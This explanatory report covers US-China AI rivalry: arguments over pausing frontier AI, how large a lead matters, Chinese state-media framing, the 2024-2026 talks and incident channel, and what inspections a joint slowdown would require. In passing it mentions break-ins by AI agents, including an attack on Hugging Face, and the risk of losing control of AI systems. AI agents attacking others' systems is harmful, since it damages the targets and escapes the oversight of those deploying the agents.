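Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Such states could use powerful AI to watch their citizens, attack other countries' computers or gain a military advantage. Anthropic has described a possible good version of 2028, in which democracies have a commanding lead, and a bad one, in which the Chinese Communist Party is merely close to the front. Anthropic therefore sees a danger even if China is still slightly behind.

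In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and skilled workers also affect a country's power. He asks why anyone should assume that America could still control AI if it became so powerful that none of these mattered.

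His last question is the hardest for supporters of racing to answer. A short Chinese lead looks disastrous only if AI will be extremely powerful. In that case, supporters also have to show that American companies could control their own systems without the extra time a slowdown would provide.

The fourth claim is therefore plausible if China's lead would be large and lasting, but weak if it would be only a month or two. Few people who warn about China say which kind of lead they mean.

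### Is any lead large enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that America needed tighter chip controls and less distillation so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, and Jake Sullivan said almost the same about chips in 2022.

Qian thinks no measured lead will settle the matter, because the anxiety also comes from things that tests of AI models don't measure. People point to China's engineers, electricity and data, and to its success in selling AI, spreading free models and putting AI to use across the economy. She argues that these beliefs often confuse a government's plans with achievements, or a few striking cases with the general picture:

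- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have moved back to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
- **Data.** China's government and companies hold a great deal of data about people. But Chinese and American developers mostly begin training on the same internet pages, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese.

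The reaction to Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 supports her. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said the model had made everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid", after months in which America had been pulling further ahead. One visible advance by a rival seems to have affected people more than a long trend in the other direction, much as DeepSeek's did in 2025.

One good reply to Qian, though, is that tests may miss strengths that matter. A JPMorgan analysis quoted in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* found that America still led in capability while China competed hard on cost, openness and distribution. A country whose cheap models run in hospitals and offices around the world could gain influence without having the best model. But this is a weak reason to reject a slowdown at the frontier, because most of those hospitals and offices don't need the most advanced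 model. ChinaTalk also argues that revenue American companies lost by slowing down wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

Another reply is that America might be unable to regain a lead once it had lost it. With 16 times the computing power, American companies could normally speed up again and pull ahead. That might not work if AI systems did most AI research, because whoever had the best system could use it to build a better one and keep extending their lead. A few months could then matter enormously. But nobody has shown that progress would compound so quickly, and losing control of an AI system might also be irreversible.

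Uncertainty also gives officials a good reason to want a larger lead than the average estimate suggests. If China has sometimes been only four months behind, an official who plans for a seven-month lead could be badly wrong. One way to distinguish this caution from the anxiety Qian describes, which never leads to a definite answer, is to ask people to name in advance a lead at which they would agree to slow down. A cautious official might accept a two-month slowdown when every good estimate of the lead exceeds six months.

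### The debate in Chinese state media

Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) think that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The article appeared in *Global Times*, which the Chinese Communist Party controls. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for AI to develop openly for everyone's benefit.

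A state newspaper chooses experts who support the official line, so the article doesn't show what Chinese researchers or leaders privately believe. It also leaves out the Chinese scientists who share the fear of disaster. But it correctly describes part of Amodei's plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* confirms that he wants limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, along with stronger measures against model theft and distillation. A proposal to slow down together while also widening the American lead can easily look like a trick to people in Beijing.

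Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay counts against that prediction. The delay is what CSET calls a costly signal, but it was short, and outsiders can't easily check how much work stopped.

### Talks from 2023 to Shenzhen

The two governments began formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after President Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

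Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their published accounts. The understanding was narrow and did not require either side to give up weapons or allow inspections.

Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

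Neither text gave much detail. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, immediately said he supported talks but wouldn't let them "drift toward global governance".

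By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and that the US and China were still setting up the incident channel. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him as hoping the two countries would share good methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent's two versions allow for a person to approve every target, or only the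 start of a campaign in which machines choose the targets.

No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day they and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

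Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate regulations. The results so far are uneven:

| Subject | Source | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments' texts, September | What the talks should achieve |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' texts, September | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
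| Sharing ways to test models | Bessent's remarks, 11 November | Whether China has agreed |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks, 20 November | What "major" and "involved" mean |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, 20 November | What they would require |

Even the written commitments don't slow either country down. Bessent thought the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, so he saw no conflict between it and the AI race. He is probably right, and that may be why the two countries could agree to it. Both can keep a person involved in launching an attack and still build better AI as fast as they can.

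The competition continued throughout the talks. The new American rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said afterwards that America "must stay ahead" and that its own advanced models were the best defence against attacks using Chinese ones.

### What a joint slowdown would have to check

A joint slowdown would need much more than a hotline, because each country would gain by cheating. At a minimum, the two governments would need:

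- a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in a training run
- a reliable list of large data centres and advanced chips in both countries
- a way to tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering users' questions
- a way to find hidden data centres
- checks frequent enough to catch a cheat before it gains a decisive advantage

How often inspectors would need to visit depends on how far ahead American companies are. If those companies stopped advancing and a Chinese company secretly kept its present pace, it could catch up in about seven months, so inspectors who visited once a year might arrive too late.

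Earlier arms agreements worked partly because governments could see what they had limited. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance than tests in the air. Amodei offers SALT, the American–Soviet arms limitation talks, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

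Chips are probably the easiest part to count, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations and prevent smuggling. Two governments could use something similar to check a shared limit. But China would have to accept evidence from American technology, and it is moving towards its own chips, which Nvidia can't track. The controls that protect America's lead may therefore make a later agreement harder to check.

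Counting chips would still not reveal how people use them. Inspectors inside the companies could find out more, as Amodei hopes independent evaluators will in America. But an inspector from a rival country might also learn valuable secrets, and America keeps its lead partly by protecting those secrets. A neutral inspector might help if both governments trusted it, but neither has proposed one.

Neither government has fully explained why it hasn't agreed to inspections, but their public positions make refusal unsurprising. American officials think their country is ahead, want it to stay there and oppose any international control over AI. If Chinese officials agreed, they would be accepting limits that could keep their country in second place while American chip controls remained. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices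 of the people who build and govern it. Both governments might agree and still want to make those choices themselves.

The belief that the winner takes everything makes agreement even harder. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the threshold above which two evenly matched states can both choose to pause is 1.6 if the winner gains everything. If the winner's advantage were half as large, the threshold would be about 0.3 under the same formula. A government that expected a smaller prize would therefore need much less fear of disaster to accept a joint pause.

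The incident channel could change how much each side fears a disaster. If American officials told China how the agents attacked Hugging Face, and China reported similar accidents, both governments would have better evidence of the danger. But an honest report would also reveal what a country's AI can do, which could raise the other side's fear of falling behind.
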